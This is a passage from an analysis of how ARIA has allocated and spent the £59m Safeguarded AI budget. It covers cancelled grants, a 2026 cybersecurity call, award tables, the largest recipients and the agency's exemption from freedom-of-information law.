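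The two cancellations removed £26.4m of planned awards, or 45% of the £59m. ARIA did not need the break clause for either, because it had not yet signed the agreements. The main loss was the money and time spent preparing for the £18m grant. ARIA's call offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals, and ARIA listed TA2 awards of that length at £1m in its upcoming contracts for spring 2025.

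ARIA did not cut the programme's overall budget. As of early December 2026, ARIA still described Safeguarded AI as "backed by £59m". It has redirected the money towards a broader set of tools and towards cybersecurity. (It has also reused a label: "TA2" now means applications, so a recent reference to TA2 funding has nothing to do with the cancelled grant.)

### The 2026 cybersecurity call

The new applications call closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA wanted to know how ambitious a security-critical system people could now verify with the help of AI. It offered £2.5m to £3.5m to each "Blue Team" to build software components and prove that they had certain security properties, and £2m to £3m to a "Red Team" to attack the results. The Red Team matters because a correct proof can still rest on a wrong assumption about what an attacker can do.

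By early December, ARIA had not yet named the winners but had opened a further call for Blue Teams, with no fixed closing date. It reviews applications quarterly, expects to fund only a few projects and says it may make no awards in some quarters. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, which should give ARIA frequent chances to stop work that is going badly.

In a forecast published in summer 2026, ARIA listed £10m for a rolling call shared by Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, a programme on secure cooperation between AI agents. ARIA did not say how it would divide the money between the two programmes, so none of it can safely be added to the Safeguarded AI total.

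### What ARIA has actually awarded

This count comes from ARIA's quarterly lists for July 2024 to June 2026, apart from October to December 2025.

| Quarter | New Safeguarded AI agreements | Value (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 21 | 5.256 |
| October–December 2024 | 3 | 1.163 |
| January–March 2025 | 11 | 5.063 |
| April–June 2025 | 7 | 3.434 |
| July–September 2025 | 9 | 14.781 |
| January–March 2026 | 1 | 0.186 |
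| April–June 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | **29.883** |

The first row leaves out an apparent duplicate. ARIA listed four agreements with the University of Oxford that quarter, two of them identical, but its web page on the theory projects lists only three led from Oxford. Two of the agreements in the April to June 2025 row appear to be seed projects. Without them, the total for the programme itself is £29.1m.

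ARIA has also increased the value of some agreements. These increases are harder to trace because the lists of them do not name the programme, but they do give each agreement's new total. Subtracting the increase from that total gives the previous value, which can be compared with the earlier lists. In April 2026, for example, ARIA added £5,690,528 to an agreement with the software company HASH, bringing the total to £6,508,662. The previous value was therefore £818,134, exactly the amount ARIA had listed for HASH's Safeguarded AI agreement of December 2024.

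The same method links three other recipients to the programme: the research lab Ink & Switch, the University of Birmingham and Topos Research UK, which works on applied mathematics. ARIA had already increased the Topos agreement once, in January 2026. The five increases total £9.7m, including £9.1m from April and May 2026. Adding them brings the programme's total to £38.8m.

Two further increases probably belong in the total, and would raise it to £42.4m. In June 2026, ARIA raised an agreement with Galois, another software company, from £177,006 to £3,384,131. The agreement began as a seed project but is now far above the £500,000 limit for seeds, so the extra money may well come from Safeguarded AI. ARIA also added £376,814 to an agreement with the Topos Institute in the US, whose other agreements in the lists are all for Safeguarded AI.

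ARIA cancelled TA3's second phase, for which it had planned £8.4m. But through the extensions it gave a further £6.6m in total to HASH and Birmingham, which both appear to have been first-phase TA3 teams. That is over three-quarters of the planned amount, so much of the money may still have gone to applications, but to teams ARIA already knew instead of the winners of a new competition.

### The largest recipients

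| Recipient | New agreements (£m) | Increases (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | 3.858 | 5.691 | 9.549 |
| Ink & Switch | 3.202 | 1.713 | 4.915 |
| Obsidian Systems | 3.998 | 0 | 3.998 |
| Topos Research UK | 1.914 | 1.450 | 3.365 |
| University of Birmingham | 1.803 | 0.886 | 2.689 |
| University of Oxford | 2.284 | 0 | 2.284 |

HASH accounts for about a quarter of the £38.8m. Its row leaves out a £44,099 letter of intent from June 2025, which ARIA lists separately and may overlap with a later contract. HASH's first project aimed to make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable. The company interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply chains. In July 2025 it won a second agreement, worth £3.0m, at about the time ARIA was hiring teams to build the tools.

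Most of the early awards went to universities, but the largest since mid-2025 have gone to companies and independent research organisations because the programme has moved from theory to software. In July 2025 ARIA gave Obsidian Systems, a software company, £4.0m for 27 months, more than it had agreed to pay all the university theory teams together.

A signed agreement is also a poor guide to how fast ARIA will spend the money. At an even pace, Obsidian's contract would cost about £444,000 a quarter, but ARIA listed only £196,028 in payments to the company from January to March 2026. Ink & Switch received £396,796 in the same quarter, compared with about £229,000 at an even pace. That faster pace may be why ARIA raised Ink & Switch's contract by £1.7m in April without extending its term.

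### Budget, awards and spending

| | £m | Share of £59m |
|---|---|---|
| Announced budget | 59.0 | 100% |
| Agreements signed by 30 June 2026 | 38.8 | 66% |
| Agreements signed by 31 March 2026 | 29.7 | 50% |
| Estimated spending by 31 March 2026 | 13–15 | 22–25% |

The last row is an estimate because the £16.9m that ARIA recorded for the whole opportunity space includes seed projects. Subtracting that estimate from the row above leaves about £15m to £17m that, at the end of March 2026, ARIA had agreed to pay for future work on Safeguarded AI. This is around 4% of ARIA's total commitments of £370.4m.

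The figures for agreements are more likely to be too low than too high. They leave out one quarter, all agreements of £25,000 or less, and any increase of less than half an agreement's original value. The Topos Institute agreement is some evidence that the missing quarter matters. It had roughly doubled, from £304,866 to £617,188, before the increase in May 2026, and no list in this count shows how. However, the lists do not report when ARIA ends an agreement early, so the count would still include any such agreement. The first list also excludes VAT, while the later ones include it where it applies.

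The lists seem reliable for what they cover. The listed agreements with Activation Partners total £60.9m, almost exactly the £61m in the annual report.

About £20m of the £59m remained unsigned at the end of June 2026, or nearer £17m if the increases for Galois and the Topos Institute are counted as signed. That would pay for the Red Team and about five Blue Teams at the middle of the funding ranges in the cybersecurity call.

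### Freedom of information

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so it does not have to say, for example, whether it has ever used the break clause on a Safeguarded AI team. When the ARIA Bill was before Parliament, opposition politicians and the Campaign for Freedom of Information objected that an agency spending £800m of public money on risky projects needed more scrutiny than most. They pointed out that DARPA, the model for ARIA, has to answer requests under the equivalent US law.

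Ministers replied that handling requests would burden a small agency meant to move quickly. They argued that its annual reports, audited accounts and accountability to Parliament would provide enough oversight.

The published information on Safeguarded AI supports a good part of the ministers' case. An outsider can trace most of the money to its recipients, with dates and amounts. But they have to match increases to programmes by subtraction, guess the technical area of each agreement and do without any record of cancellations. ARIA must already hold all of this information, so adding it to the quarterly lists would take little work.

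Universities are still subject to the Act, so a member of the public could ask Birmingham or Oxford about their agreements. The Act does not cover HASH, Ink & Switch or Obsidian Systems, which are private organisations and hold three of the four largest totals.
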